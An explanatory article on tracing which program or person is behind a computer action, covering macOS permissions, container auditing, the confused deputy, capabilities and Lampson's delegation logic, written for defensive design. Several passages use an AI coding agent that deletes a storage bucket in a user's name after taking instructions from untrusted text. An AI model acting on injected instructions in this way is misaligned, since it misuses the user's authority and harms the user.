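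The developer found a solution in the source code of a debugger. A parent process can set a "disclaim" flag when it starts a child, which makes the child responsible for itself. Qt adopted this for Qt Creator 7. The cases below show how the responsible app depends on the way a program starts.

| How the program starts | Identity that TCC uses |
|---|---|
| A user types ls in Terminal | Terminal |
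| A user opens a test app from Finder, the macOS file manager | The test app |
| A user starts the same test app from iTerm2, another terminal program | iTerm2 |
| Qt Creator launches a test app without the disclaim flag | Qt Creator |
| Qt Creator launches a test app with the disclaim flag | The test app |
| Xcode 26.3 runs its Claude agent | The agent's program file |

macOS also can't distinguish a script's file operations from those of the interpreter that runs it. If Alice gives the Python interpreter itself access to her desktop, any Python script can use that access.

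### What an app's identity can and cannot settle

Giving programs separate identities protects Alice from some of her own software. *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that under macOS 27, Terminal could no longer read the Firefox profile folder, although both programs ran for the same user. File permissions alone would have allowed the access. On Android, a log that includes the UID can show whether the game or the mail app sent a request.

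Android and macOS lose different parts of the chain of requests. On Android, a Binder message identifies the app that called the service directly, but may not show who asked that app to act. On macOS, TCC usually attributes a request to an app further up the chain, so its decision doesn't distinguish between the tools that app started. Neither identity changes when two requesters use the same app. A command can be attributed to Terminal whether Alice typed it, her agent issued it, or the agent took it from a stranger's text.

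macOS gets closer to the requester when Alice picks a file in an Open window. A separate system process displays the files, and TCC treats her choice as a sign of intent, so the app can read that file without a broader permission. This is better evidence of what she wanted than a switch she turned on months earlier.

Such a switch may prove little, as a dispute in September 2026 showed. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* reports that a columnist found Meta's Muse app could read his messages although he believed he had denied it permission, and that Meta replied he must have granted it. Apple responded with clearer warnings and finer permissions in a test version of macOS 27.3. International Business Times' *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* reports that a user can, for example, let an agent control Mail but not Messages,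 or make it ask every time.

The test version also displays an indicator when one app uses the new permission to control another, according to Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* (2026). If an agent sends an email through Mail, Alice can now see that another app is controlling Mail. But the indicator doesn't show whether the agent is following her instructions or instructions in a message it has just read.

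## What is lost when one program asks another to act?

When Alice's build script starts the cloud tool directly, the tool inherits her user ID and login UID, and its parent number leads back towards her shell. Many programs instead send a message to a broker, a program that is already running and carries out or starts work for others. A broker normally acts under the labels it received when it started, perhaps when the machine booted. The kernel delivers the message but doesn't copy the sender's labels onto the broker or anything the broker starts.

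### Schedulers, service managers and container daemons

Running a job through a scheduler loses relatively little information about who is behind it. When cron, a standard Unix scheduler, runs a backup that Alice scheduled for 2 a.m., the job normally has her user ID and login UID, but its parent is cron and its audit session number is new. If her agent added the job to her schedule, the job looks the same as if she had added it herself, and none of its labels identifies the session in which the agent ran.

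With a service manager such as systemd, the account usually changes too. If Alice asks systemd to restart a database, the database runs under its own service account and has no login UID, because it is a child of systemd. Her request leaves a record only if another program, such as sudo, logged it.

A container daemon can hide more, because the work it starts may be Alice's own. A container is a group of processes that share the machine's kernel but have their own view of files, process numbers and network connections. Docker, a widely used container system, has a client, which Alice runs, and a background daemon, which creates the containers.

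Walsh (2018), in *Podman*, compared Docker with Podman, a container system from his employer, Red Hat. Podman has no daemon on Linux, and its containers descend from the command that the user ran. Walsh printed the login UID from inside a container of each kind. Podman's container gave 3267, which was his own UID, and Docker's gave 4294967295, the value for "unset". He then had each kind of container open the host's password file for writing. Both audit records listed root as the account, but only the Podman record also had Walsh's name as the login UID and the number of his session. ADMIN Magazine's *Managing containers with Podman* reports the same difference from 2019, with a login UID of 1000. The tests are old, but Docker still has the division into client and daemon that causes this result.

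Suppose Alice's build script runs the cloud tool in a Docker container, as many build scripts do. The script starts the Docker client, which has all of Alice's labels. The client sends a message to the daemon, and the tool starts in another part of the process tree. An investigator who follows the tool's parents upwards reaches init without passing the script, the agent or Alice's shell. The remaining link is the client's log entry from a moment earlier, which the investigator has to match to the tool by time and command line.

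| How Alice starts a program | Parent process | Account | Login UID |
|---|---|---|---|
| She types a command | Her shell | Hers | Hers |
| Cron runs it at 2 a.m. | Cron | Hers | Hers, with a new audit session |
| She asks systemd to restart a service | systemd | The service's | Unset |
| She uses sudo and Podman to run a container | Podman's monitor process | root, by default | Hers |
| She uses Docker to run a container | A Docker helper process | root, by default | Unset |

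A daemon can make up for some of this by logging who sent the request. Karasek (2017), in *Format of docker audit log is malformed*, reproduces such a record from Red Hat's version of Docker. The daemon's own login UID was unset, but a second login UID, 1000, appeared later in the same line with the user name "origin" and the command the container was to run.

The record was hard to use, though. Two of its fields were named "auid", so software that expected one value per name could confuse the daemon with its caller. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux 7.4, the record also lacked the container's ID, so it showed that user 1000 had started a container but not which one. A Red Hat engineer found that the daemon set up its audit logging before the logging code could look up containers, and submitted a fix in January 2018. Even a complete record covers only requests to the daemon. Later actions by the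 container's processes appear in other records, which lack a login UID, and an investigator has to join the two.

### One process, two user IDs

A container system on Linux builds each container from several kernel features, chiefly namespaces, and no single kernel object corresponds to the whole container. A namespace gives a group of processes its own version of a resource, such as the list of process IDs. A user namespace does this for UIDs, so a process can have different UIDs inside and outside its container.

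Suppose Alice runs Podman without root on her Linux laptop, and the system has reserved the 65,536 UIDs from 100000 to 165535 for her containers. Podman normally maps the container's root account, UID 0, to Alice's own UID, 1000. It maps the other UIDs to the reserved range in order, so for a container UID u from 1 to 65,536,

UID outside = 100000 + (u − 1)

A database that runs as UID 2000 inside the container therefore has UID 101999 outside it. Files that the database writes to a folder shared with the laptop belong to UID 101999. Walsh started a container as user 65536 and it ran, but one he started as user 70000 failed because that UID is beyond the usual range.

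No account on the laptop has the number 101999, so an investigator who finds that number in a log needs the list of reserved ranges to connect it to Alice. Podman preserves her login UID, which identifies her directly.

Without a user namespace, which Docker doesn't use by default, a UID is the same number inside a container and on the host, but it may belong to a different person in each. Red Hat's *Audit logs in enriched format log events for containers resolve to wrong UID/GID* describes a container user A and a host user B who both had UID 56789. When A did something in the container, the audit log gave B's name. The raw UID would have been better evidence than the name the logging software added.

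Podman's inheritance of the login UID can also mislead. If Alice starts a container that has its own remote-login service and a colleague logs in there, the service should replace Alice's login UID with the colleague's. It can't do so if an administrator has locked login UIDs. Briggs's *Current problematic cases with immutable loginuid* (2021) lists containers started in a user's session among such cases.

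### The proposed audit container identifier

Richard Guy Briggs, who worked on Linux auditing at Red Hat, told a conference that auditing was meant to provide a secure trail that could be used in court (Edge, 2016, *Audit, namespaces, and containers*). He also tried to extend that trail to containers. When asked whether he had given up, Briggs (2019) replied that he had not, and that the work had already taken more than five years and eight earlier revisions.

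*audit: implement container identifier* (Briggs, 2021), version 11 of his proposal, would let a container system write a number into a special file belonging to a process. The kernel would log the assignment, and the process's descendants would inherit the number. The kernel would then add the number to any audited event these processes caused. In one of Briggs's examples, a small program labelled 123459 opens a temporary file, and the log contains 123459 alongside the usual UIDs and program name.

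Some events don't belong to any one process. For a network packet, the kernel would list every container that shares the network namespace, so another of the examples ends with two candidate containers, 123452 and 123451. Even a single number would identify only the container, so an investigator would still need a record of who asked for it, like the one from Red Hat's Docker, to trace the event to Alice.

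Paul Moore, who maintains the kernel's audit code, reviewed the proposal in *Audit container ID patchset v11 comments* (2021) and asked for many changes, including several to how the code locked and released shared data. Version 11 appears to be the last, and there is no sign that the standard kernel has adopted the identifier. In March and April 2026, kernel developers were discussing a narrower proposal, *Add LSM_AUDIT_DATA_NS for namespace audit records* (2026), which would add a namespace's type and number to some audit records from Linux security modules. Containers can share a namespace, so this number would not reliably identify a container either.

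### Hardy's compiler

A broker that can't keep its requesters' permissions apart from its own may allow something it should refuse. The standard example is a "nearly true story" from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). It happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on shared computers.

1. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Users could give the compiler the name of a file for optional debugging output.
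2. The company wanted statistics on which language features people used, so its programmers made the compiler write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To permit this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory.
4. The same directory contained BILL, the file with the company's billing information.
5. A user who had come to know the name asked the compiler to put its debugging output in BILL.
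6. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL for writing. The system found the licence and allowed it, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy finds a flaw in each check that might have prevented this. Restricting output to the user's own directory would have blocked users who had good reasons to send it elsewhere. Refusing any name in SYSX could have blocked someone with proper access to that directory, and the directory name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the output code. A check for BILL alone would have left other sensitive files exposed, and the programmers would have had to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

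The output code was correct when it was written, but became wrong when Tymshare granted the licence for an unrelated purpose. Someone would have had to check every place where the compiler wrote a file to notice the problem. The system's rules for opening a file were just as hard to fix. By Hardy's last count, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". Each new permission made some safe program unsafe, while adding a restriction always broke a legitimate program.

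He argues that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, but no way to specify which one applied to a request. It was supposed to write the statistics under the licence and the debugging output under the user's authority, but the system had no way to distinguish the two kinds of request.

### Ambient authority

The licence is a clear case of what security researchers call ambient authority, though Hardy doesn't use the term. Ambient authority is permission that applies to whatever a process asks for, without the process having to select it. The compiler supplied only a file name, and the system checked whether any of the compiler's permissions covered it. Whoever chose the name could therefore choose, in effect, which permission the compiler used.

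Most programs on Alice's laptop have ambient authority. Her cloud tool can delete a bucket given only its name, because it finds her saved key by itself. Her coding agent poses a similar problem, made worse because it reads text from many people while using her permissions.

### Adopting the caller's identity

Tymshare first tried to fix this with a system call that let the compiler "switch hats", choosing whether a request came under its own licence or the user's authority. If the compiler had opened the debugging file under the user's authority, the request for BILL would have failed. Current systems offer a more general version, in which a broker identifies its caller and then takes on that caller's permissions.

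Programs on the same Unix machine often communicate through Unix sockets, which are local connections that the kernel manages. On Linux, a broker can get its caller's peer credentials from the kernel, so the caller can't forge them. These are the process number, UID and group ID of the process that connected. A broker running as root can then change its effective UID and its groups to the caller's before it opens a file. It can also use the process number to look up the caller's login UID for its own log.

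The kernel records the peer credentials when the connection opens. If the connecting process passes the open connection to another program, the broker still receives the credentials of the process that connected. That process may also exit before the broker looks up its process ID, and a new process may have the same ID by then. As with Android's Binder, the credentials cover only the immediate caller, so a broker that receives a request from another broker sees that broker's service account instead of Alice's account.

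On Windows, a thread in the broker can impersonate the caller. When the caller connects, it can choose one of four impersonation levels to limit what the broker may do with the caller's identity.

| Impersonation level | What the broker can do |
|---|---|
| Anonymous | It can neither identify the caller nor act as the caller |
| Identification | It can read the caller's identity and groups and use them in its own checks, but can't open files as the caller |
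| Impersonation | It can act as the caller on the broker's own computer |
| Delegation | It can also act as the caller on other computers |

Programmers can easily get impersonation wrong. If the call that begins it fails and the broker doesn't check the result, the broker keeps acting with its own permissions, which are often greater than the caller's. If the broker starts a new process while impersonating Alice, the process gets the broker's token by default, not hers. The caller is also at risk, because an attacker who controls a service may persuade a more powerful program to connect to it and then act as that program. Windows therefore generally requires a special privilege to impersonate another account at the two higher levels, but many service accounts have that privilege.

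Impersonation would have protected the billing file, but it can make attribution worse. While the broker uses Alice's identity, its file accesses are attributed to her, even if it has misread her request. An investigator may need the process ID to find out that a broker was involved.

Hardy objected that switching hats didn't generalise. Some of Tymshare's programs soon needed more than two sources of authority. The system also had ways of granting authority over things other than files, and its programmers found no obvious way to extend hat switching to those mechanisms.

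### Sending the permission with the request

Hardy preferred to combine the name of a resource with the permission to use it. An unforgeable token called a capability would identify the resource and let its holder use it in a particular way. The compiler would permanently hold a capability for STAT, which it would use to write statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would send the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would use that capability to write the output. A user without access to BILL would have no capability for it to send, and knowing the file's name would not help.

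Ordinary Unix has something close to this. When a program opens a file, the kernel gives it a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file within that process. In UT Austin's lecture slides on Hardy's case, *The Confused Deputy*, the program that launches the compiler opens the debugging file with its own limited permissions, then passes the descriptor to the compiler by inheritance or over a Unix socket. The compiler can't reach another file by guessing a descriptor number. The same thing happens when Alice sends a command's output to a file with the ">" sign, because her shell opens the file and the command inherits the descriptor.

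A normal Unix program can still open other files by name, so it has ambient authority as well as its descriptors. Hardy warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes got more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. His company's operating system, KeyKOS, used capabilities for everything. He reported that capability-based systems were usually smaller than comparable systems with access lists, because capabilities replaced several other mechanisms, but he gave no measurements.

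Linux uses the word "capabilities" differently, for the separate powers into which it divides root's authority. These are ambient, meaning that a process that has one doesn't attach it to a particular request. Researchers often call Hardy's kind object-capabilities to avoid confusion.

### Who is responsible when a capability is used?

Capabilities have been contentious. Habitat Chronicles (2017), a blog by advocates of the idea, blames part of the resistance on academic tribalism and calls some of it nonsense. A more serious criticism is that a capability works for whoever holds it, so it can show that a request is allowed without showing who made it. In *Do capabilities work?* (2015), a mailing-list discussion, one participant complained that without a lot of help from the system, nobody could find out who had been able to read a file.

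Miller, Donnelley and Karp (2007), in *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems*, accepted that this criticism had been valid until then. In their comparison, a system with access lists tags every action with a user, so it can log whom to blame and whose access to suspend. But it does little to limit the damage beforehand, because even a game of solitaire runs with all its user's permissions. With capabilities, a user can give the game only the permissions it needs, but if something goes wrong, the system has no record of whom to blame.

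Their protocol, Horton, adds that record without changing the underlying capability system. The paper explains it with three people, Alice, Bob and Carol, who don't trust one another. Alice's program A asks Bob's program B to do something with C, a resource such as a wiki page that Carol provides. If A simply gave B its own capability for C, Carol would blame Alice for whatever Bob did with it.

In Horton, A reaches B and C through pairs of intermediaries. The proxy on Alice's side forwards her requests and is labelled with the person responsible for the service. The stub on the provider's side receives the requests and is labelled with the person responsible for making them. Alice's proxy for B thus has Bob's label, and Bob's matching stub has Alice's. Sharing C then works like this:

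1. A sends B a request that mentions C, and Alice's proxy for B intercepts it.
2. The proxy asks Carol's stub to set up separate access to C for Bob.
3. Carol's side creates a new stub for C and labels it with Bob's identity.
4. Carol's side wraps the new stub so that only Bob can open it, and returns the package to Alice's proxy.
5. The proxy logs the request and sends it to Bob's stub, together with the package and Carol's identity. Bob's stub logs that Alice made the request.
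6. Bob's side opens the package, creates a proxy for C and labels it with Carol's identity.
7. B receives this proxy and uses C through it. Carol can now log B's requests under Bob's name, and Bob can log C's behaviour under Carol's.

If Bob defaces the wiki page, Carol can shut off her stubs for Bob without affecting Alice. Alice can bypass the procedure by giving Bob her own access to C, but Carol will then hold her responsible for how he uses it.

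The package has to prevent two kinds of fraud. If Alice could open it, she could send her own requests through Bob's stub, and Carol would blame Bob. Miller and colleagues published a case called "Alice frames Bob" with the code, among other attacks on simpler versions. Sealing the stub so that only Bob can open it would prevent this, but Alice could still seal a fake stub for Bob and say it came from Carol. Bob would then blame Carol for any bad service he received.

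Horton therefore seals a small function in the package instead of the stub. When Bob's side opens the package, it calls the function and gives it a box that only Carol can open, which contains the means of delivering a stub to Bob. If the function came from Carol, it can open the box and deliver the real stub, but if Alice made the function, it can't open the box and Bob gets nothing. This resembles public-key encryption, in which anyone can lock a message for Carol but only Carol can unlock it.

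Miller and colleagues explain how Alice can introduce Bob to Carol, but not how the first trusted relationships form. Carol also has to judge for herself whether Bob is a separate person. If "Bob" is another name that Alice uses, Carol learns nothing useful from the new label.

Horton's logs are also weak evidence for anyone outside the relationship. The protocol is designed to avoid non-repudiation, so Carol's log can justify her decision to cut Bob off but can't prove to a third party that Bob sent a particular request. The paper also accepts that Bob can mislead himself by putting false data in his own log. The labels identify only parties that have an identity in the protocol, so if a stranger tricks Bob's program into defacing the page, Carol's log still gives Bob's name.

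In Horton, Carol has to take part each time Alice shares access to C. The paper mentions two earlier systems, Petmail and SPKI, that don't require this. Karp, one of Horton's designers, later wrote in *A thought on principals* (2025) that assigning responsibility is more direct when the capabilities are certificates. Certificates are signed statements that can identify who granted a permission and to whom, whereas Horton had to work with references to objects in running programs, and those references contain no names.

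## How can "A is acting for B" be stated exactly?

A certificate is useful only if the server that receives it can work out what it implies. When Alice's agent asks a storage server to delete a bucket "for Alice", the phrase could mean that the agent claims to be passing on her wish, that she has agreed to let it act for her, or that it may do anything she may do. Lampson and colleagues devised a logic with a separate formula for each meaning. A server can use the logic to prove that a request should be granted, and an investigator can read the proof afterwards.

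### "Says" and "speaks for"

The formula "A says s" links a principal A to a statement s, which may be a fact or a request such as "delete the bucket". Here "says" means that others may proceed as though A had uttered s, even if A was absent and never saw s.

The other basic relation is "speaks for", written A ⇒ B. Whatever A says then counts as said by B:

if A ⇒ B and A says s, then B says s

Suppose Alice's cryptographic key speaks for Alice. A server that receives a deletion request signed with the key may conclude that Alice says "delete the bucket". The relation also forms chains. Each member of a group speaks for the group, so if Alice belongs to Engineers, her key speaks for Engineers too. She can then open a folder whose access list contains only the group's name.

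Formally, A ⇒ B means A = A ∧ B, where A ∧ B is A and B together. Adding B's agreement to A's changes nothing, because A's agreement already includes B's. A is therefore at least as powerful as B on every subject. Lampson and colleagues mention a narrower relation that would cover only reading, for example, but they limit authority through roles instead.

### Why a channel is a principal

A person's statement reaches a program through keystrokes, wires or network messages, so the program has access only to the message and the channel on which it arrived. Lampson and colleagues therefore count channels, such as terminal lines, network addresses and encryption keys, as principals. In their theory, only a channel can say something to a computer directly. For example, a person can sign a statement s with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key K. If the check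 succeeds, the receiver takes "K says s" as an assumption.

To conclude that Alice says s, the receiver also needs a reason to believe that K ⇒ Alice. If a thief copies her secret key, K ⇒ Alice is no longer a safe assumption, but the receiver can't tell, just as it can't tell when a password has been stolen.

One channel can carry several others. If a laptop's operating system labels each outgoing message with the process that sent it, the messages from process 6389 form a subchannel of the laptop's channel. The subchannel is no more trustworthy than the channel that carries it.

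### Compound principals

The source of a request is often a combination of people, machines and programs. The logic has four ways of combining them.

- **A ∧ B**, or "A and B", says s if A says s and B says s. A bank might require this of two managers before it makes a large payment.
- **A as R**, or "A in role R", is A with reduced authority, such as an administrator reading mail as an ordinary user. A role can also stand for a program, so "Laptop as Editor" is the laptop while it runs the editor.
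- **B | A**, or "B quoting A", says s if B says that A says s.
- **B for A** says s if B says that A says s and A has delegated to B.

Any program can quote Alice. If a game sends the message "Alice says delete the bucket", then Game | Alice says "delete the bucket", even if Alice never asked for this. "Game for Alice" also requires her consent. *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*, the companion paper on the theory by Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, likewise describes quoting as speaking on someone's behalf without necessarily having proof of a delegation.

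"Agent for Alice" keeps both names, so a server can give this combination fewer permissions than Alice has on her own. If the agent instead speaks for Alice (Agent ⇒ Alice), each of its requests counts as a request from Alice, and the conclusion no longer names the agent. Unix does much the same when the agent inherits Alice's user ID.

### The handoff and delegation axioms

A principal can let another speak for it by saying so. This is the handoff axiom:

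if A says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A

Lampson and colleagues justify it by pointing out that B could get the same result by asking A to repeat each request. They also derive a more general rule, in which the permission may come from any principal A′ that already speaks for A:

if A′ ⇒ A and A′ says (B ⇒ A), then B ⇒ A

Servers use this rule to connect keys with names. A certification authority is an organisation or program that a server trusts to state which key belongs to whom. If the authority's key speaks for Alice and signs the statement "K ⇒ Alice", the server may conclude that K ⇒ Alice. The server must trust the authority very broadly, since an authority that can speak for Alice could also state that a stranger's key speaks for her.

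The axiom causes trouble with groups. Because Alice speaks for Engineers, it would let her add anyone she liked to the group. Lampson and colleagues admit in a footnote that the axiom is too powerful and that it would be better to assume only some instances of it. Abadi and colleagues decline to adopt it as a general axiom for the same reason.

Delegation needs a further axiom:

A ∧ (B | A) ⇒ (B for A)

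If A says something and B says it while quoting A, it counts as coming from "B for A". To set up a delegation, A and B both state "(B | A) ⇒ (B for A)". A states it to delegate, and B states it while quoting A to accept. Lampson and colleagues require both steps because a request from "B for A" draws on the authority of both principals, so both should consent.

### Alice's delegation, step by step

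Suppose Alice's agent has its own key, and the storage owner has put "Agent for Alice" on the bucket's access list. K(Alice) and K(Agent) are Alice's and the agent's public keys, and d is the statement "(Agent | Alice) ⇒ (Agent for Alice)". The server's derivation is as follows.

1. Certificates from an authority that the server trusts establish that K(Alice) ⇒ Alice and K(Agent) ⇒ Agent.
2. Alice's signed delegation arrives as "K(Alice) says d". Her key speaks for her, so Alice says d.
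3. The agent's acceptance arrives as "K(Agent) says Alice says d". The agent's key speaks for the agent, so Agent | Alice says d.
4. Since both say d, Alice ∧ (Agent | Alice) says d.
5. By the delegation axiom, Alice ∧ (Agent | Alice) speaks for "Agent for Alice". The general handoff rule then lets the server conclude that d is true.
6. The request arrives as "K(Agent) says Alice says delete the bucket", so Agent | Alice says "delete the bucket".
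7. By d, Agent for Alice says "delete the bucket".
8. "Agent for Alice" is on the access list with permission to delete, so the server deletes the bucket.

Without Alice's delegation, the agent can still sign its acceptance and its request, so steps 3 and 6 still work. Step 4 fails because only Agent | Alice says d. The agent can't fix this by repeating d, because Agent | Alice can hand off the authority of "Agent for Alice" only if it already speaks for that principal, which is what d states. The server can establish only that the agent quotes Alice, so it refuses the request unless the owner has also put "Agent | Alice" on the list and so agreed to trust the agent's account of what Alice said.

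In the deletion described at the start, the cloud tool used Alice's saved key, so the proof is much shorter. The server receives "K(Alice) says delete the bucket" and concludes that Alice says it. No delegation is necessary, and neither the agent nor the tool appears in the proof.

Lampson and colleagues suggest writing each proof into the audit log, as a full account of what access the server granted and why. For the eight steps above, the entry would include Alice's signed delegation and the agent's signed request as separate items. An investigator could then tell that Alice authorised the agent and that the agent made this request, which the cloud log in the original story can't show.

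Abadi and colleagues show that finding a proof takes exponential time in a fairly general version of the problem, so both papers restrict how people may write access lists. The server can then compare a request with a list entry part by part. In an example from Lampson and colleagues, a request comes from "WS as Taos as Accounting for bwl", meaning the user bwl working through an accounting program on the workstation WS, which runs the Taos operating system. The access list contains "SRC-node as Accounting for bwl". WS running Taos belongs to the group SRC-node and the other parts match, so the server grants the request.

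### How Taos put the logic into practice

*Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes a working system based on this logic. Nearly 80 researchers and administrative staff used it daily for a year. Its designers simplified the delegation axiom so that A's statement alone proved the delegation, but a program still had to claim the delegation before using it.

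Taos didn't expect programmers to write formulas. A program handled identities as two types of object. A Prin represented any principal, such as the sender of a message, while an Auth represented a principal that the program itself could speak for. In Taos, Alice's session would have delegated to her agent like this:

1. The agent sends its identity to Alice's session, which receives it as a Prin.
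2. The session calls Delegate with its own Auth and the agent's Prin, and gets a new Auth that records the delegation.
3. The session sends this to the agent, which receives it as a Prin. The agent can look up whose authority it is before accepting.
4. The agent calls Claim and gets an Auth for "Agent for Alice".

When the agent later made a request, its message would carry only a 96-bit number that stood for this Auth. The credentials behind the number took up more than a kilobyte, so Taos didn't send them with every message. The server's operating system requested them from the sender's operating system when it first received the number, checked the signatures, and cached the result for up to 30 minutes. A file server therefore had to request a client's credentials at most twice in half an hour, however many files the client opened.

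Wobber and colleagues measured three operations on Firefly workstations, which had four processors running at about 2.5 million instructions per second each.

| Operation | Measured time |
|---|---|
| First request from an ordinary login session | 143 ms |
| Delegation to a user on another machine | 671 ms |
| First request that relies on such a delegation | 276 ms |

A single public-key signature took 248 milliseconds of the delegation. Later requests to the same server avoided most of this delay because the server remembered the result. Wobber and colleagues estimated that a first request would take less than 25 milliseconds on a newer DECstation 5000, so by the mid-1990s computing time was a weak objection to the design.

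The year of use is weaker evidence about delegation between programs, because the most common application, a distributed file system called Echo, used every security feature in the paper except general delegation. Its users delegated to their workstations by logging in, and the workstations then made requests for them. The performance tests covered general delegation, but they can't show whether people would have understood it or set it up correctly.

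Taos also left individual requests unsigned, because encryption in software was too slow and the machines lacked encryption hardware. It did sign the certificates that linked a channel to a principal, but an attacker who controlled the network could presumably still have forged a request on a channel that a server had already accepted.

### Ending a delegation

A delegation that never expires is dangerous if someone later takes over the machine that holds it, but users can't be expected to type a password every half-hour to renew one. At login, Taos created a long-lived delegation that worked only with a temporary session key. The workstation used this key to sign short-lived certificates and erased it when the user logged out. The delegation still existed, but nobody could use it once the last certificate expired.

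This suits a person at a desk better than an agent that works overnight. For jobs that continue after logout, Lampson and colleagues proposed a separate, highly available program that would renew the credentials until the user told it to stop. They hadn't worked out the details and called it a tricky balance of convenience, availability and security.

Chains of delegation make it harder to withdraw permission. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that schedules a data export before the company withdraws the permission it gave the agent's manager. If the agent's permission came only through the manager, the export must stop. If the company also gave the agent permission directly, the export may go ahead. Before the withdrawal, a table of current permissions would have looked the same in both cases.

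Choi and colleagues prove that one pattern of permissions can be consistent with many such differences. With ten principals below the resource's owner, there can be at least 2^45 cases (about 35 trillion) that a system has to tell apart to make every later decision correctly. The difficulty is keeping the right facts about who granted what to whom, rather than storage, since identifying one of 2^45 cases takes only 45 bits.

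Taos dealt with part of this by making delegations expire. When a certificate expired, the receiving machine requested a new one from the delegating machine. In a longer chain, the renewal request would travel back towards the original grant, and if a grant had been withdrawn, the permissions that depended on it would end. A withdrawal could take up to 30 minutes to take effect.

### Authority without intention

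The eight-step proof would be just as valid if Alice had never wanted the bucket deleted. The agent's request contains "Alice says delete the bucket", and Alice's delegation makes that quotation sufficient for access even if it is false. Lampson and colleagues warn that a principal that quotes another may be mistaken or lying.

This gap is wider for a language model than for the accounting program in their example. *Bounded Agents* (2026), a proposal for controlling delegation between AI agents, points out that the model chooses each action based on a context that includes retrieved documents and the output of other programs. The line in the project notes could therefore lead Alice's agent to send a request in her name, and the server's proof would be the same as if the idea had come from Alice.

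The designers' main answer was to delegate less authority. Lampson and colleagues advise delegating full authority only to a recipient you trust as much as yourself, and weaker authority otherwise. For example, Alice could delegate as "Alice as Tidier", and the server could let "Agent for (Alice as Tidier)" delete build files but not storage buckets. Abadi and colleagues add that a delegate may check whether a request is reasonable before passing it on. In *An Access-Control Calculus for Spanning Administrative Domains*, Howell and Kotz later extended the logic to allow restrictions on the delegation itself, and used it to model SPKI, the certificate system mentioned in the discussion of Horton.

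Restrictions like these would have saved the bucket if someone had thought to exclude it. They can't separate the wanted actions that a role permits from the unwanted ones. Abadi and colleagues concede that the meaning of delegation is "a matter of policy or convention", since it depends on what people put on access lists and on how delegators and delegates behave.

The 1992 design sensibly leaves the decision to the server, which checks the proof. A manipulated agent could misuse the authority Alice gave it, but it couldn't make the server accept a delegation she never signed. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) criticises current agent frameworks for relying on the model, the least trustworthy part of the system, to control authority.

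### Trust in the machine

The derivation assumed that the agent had its own key. In Taos, a program normally relied on the machine's operating system to identify the process that had sent a message and the program running in it. An operating system that gave false reports could attribute a game's request to the agent, and the server could not detect this. Lampson and colleagues openly accept this limitation, reasoning that anyone who trusts a machine to run a program must also trust its report of which program is running.

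Including the machine in the principal narrows the problem. Before starting a program, a machine can compute a digest, a short number that in practice identifies the program's exact contents, and compare it with a certificate for that program. The hardware can check the operating system in a similar way when the machine starts. It holds a secret key, signs a certificate for the operating system it loads, and then hides the key until the next restart. Taos only imitated this because the Firefly workstations lacked the firmware to do it securely.

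A server can also refuse requests from machines it doesn't trust. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a file server that won't let a workstation known to be malicious read a user's files, even if the user has logged in there. This protects the files only once somebody knows the workstation is malicious, so it doesn't help an investigator whose valid proof came from a laptop secretly controlled by an attacker.

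### Partial adoption

Even Taos removed much of the detail from a name before passing it to an application. Existing programs were written for simple names, so Taos had rules for shortening compound ones. For example, it shortened "Workstation for Bob" to "Bob". If Alice's agent had sent a request to such a program, the operating system would have had a name that included the agent, but the program would have received only Alice's name.

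Connecting Taos to other systems required similar compromises. A gateway let clients of the Network File System reach Echo. The gateway could prove its own identity but could only quote the user's, so the administrators created a new name for each combination of gateway and user, which could then go on Echo's access lists. Wobber and colleagues didn't try to build a gateway to Kerberos, a network login system, because it would have needed either the user's password or the powers of a Kerberos server.

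Later systems have used some of the same ideas without the whole logic. For example, an OAuth token can include an "actor" claim that names the program acting for a user, similar to "B for A". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that existing standards still define delegation too loosely for AI agents, because they don't capture the constraints and purposes under which one party may act for another. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which lets agents from different makers communicate, standardises how they identify themselves and the broad permissions they may use. Tying that authority to a specific operation, such as deleting one bucket, takes additional mechanisms.

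## What does a remote service learn about the caller?

When Alice's cloud tool contacts the storage service, the service receives a connection, with a network address and port number at each end, and whatever the tool puts in the request, including a credential. It doesn't receive the labels that her laptop keeps for the process, such as the user ID, the login UID and the parent process number. The caller's address may belong to an office router that dozens of people share. The tool's name and version are useful to an investigator, but the tool supplies them itself and could supply false ones.

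Some early network protocols did send the labels. The original Network File System let a client put its user's UID in each request, and the file server accepted the number. This was reasonable while the same administrators ran every machine, but anyone with root on one client could pose as any ordinary user. The Identification Protocol of 1993 let a server query the caller's machine for the user who owned a connection, but the answer was worthless if an attacker controlled that machine. Internet services now rely mostly on credentials, which they can check without trusting what the caller's machine reports about its users.

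### Bearer credentials and proof of possession

A bearer credential works for whoever presents it. Passwords, most OAuth tokens and most API keys (strings that programs use to log in to a service) work this way. The server can check that the credential is valid, but not how the caller got it.

Copies of credentials can remain usable for years. Truffle Security, which sells software for finding leaked credentials, checked 64,024 keys for Amazon's cloud platform, AWS, that it had found in public code, container images and datasets. According to Help Net Security's *TruffleHog AWS Analyze reduces remediation time on leaked AWS credentials* (2026), 88% of them still worked, and the median key had been active for five years. AWS had already flagged 929 of the keys as compromised, but all of them still worked.

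Coding agents create more copies of keys. Allam (2026), in *How OIDC workload identity works*, explains that an agent with the ability to run commands can read any file or environment variable that the developer's code can. If it opens a settings file to fix a bug, the key inside goes to the model's provider and ends up in the session's logs. Allam's company offers an alternative to such keys, but the mechanism he describes is easy to check.

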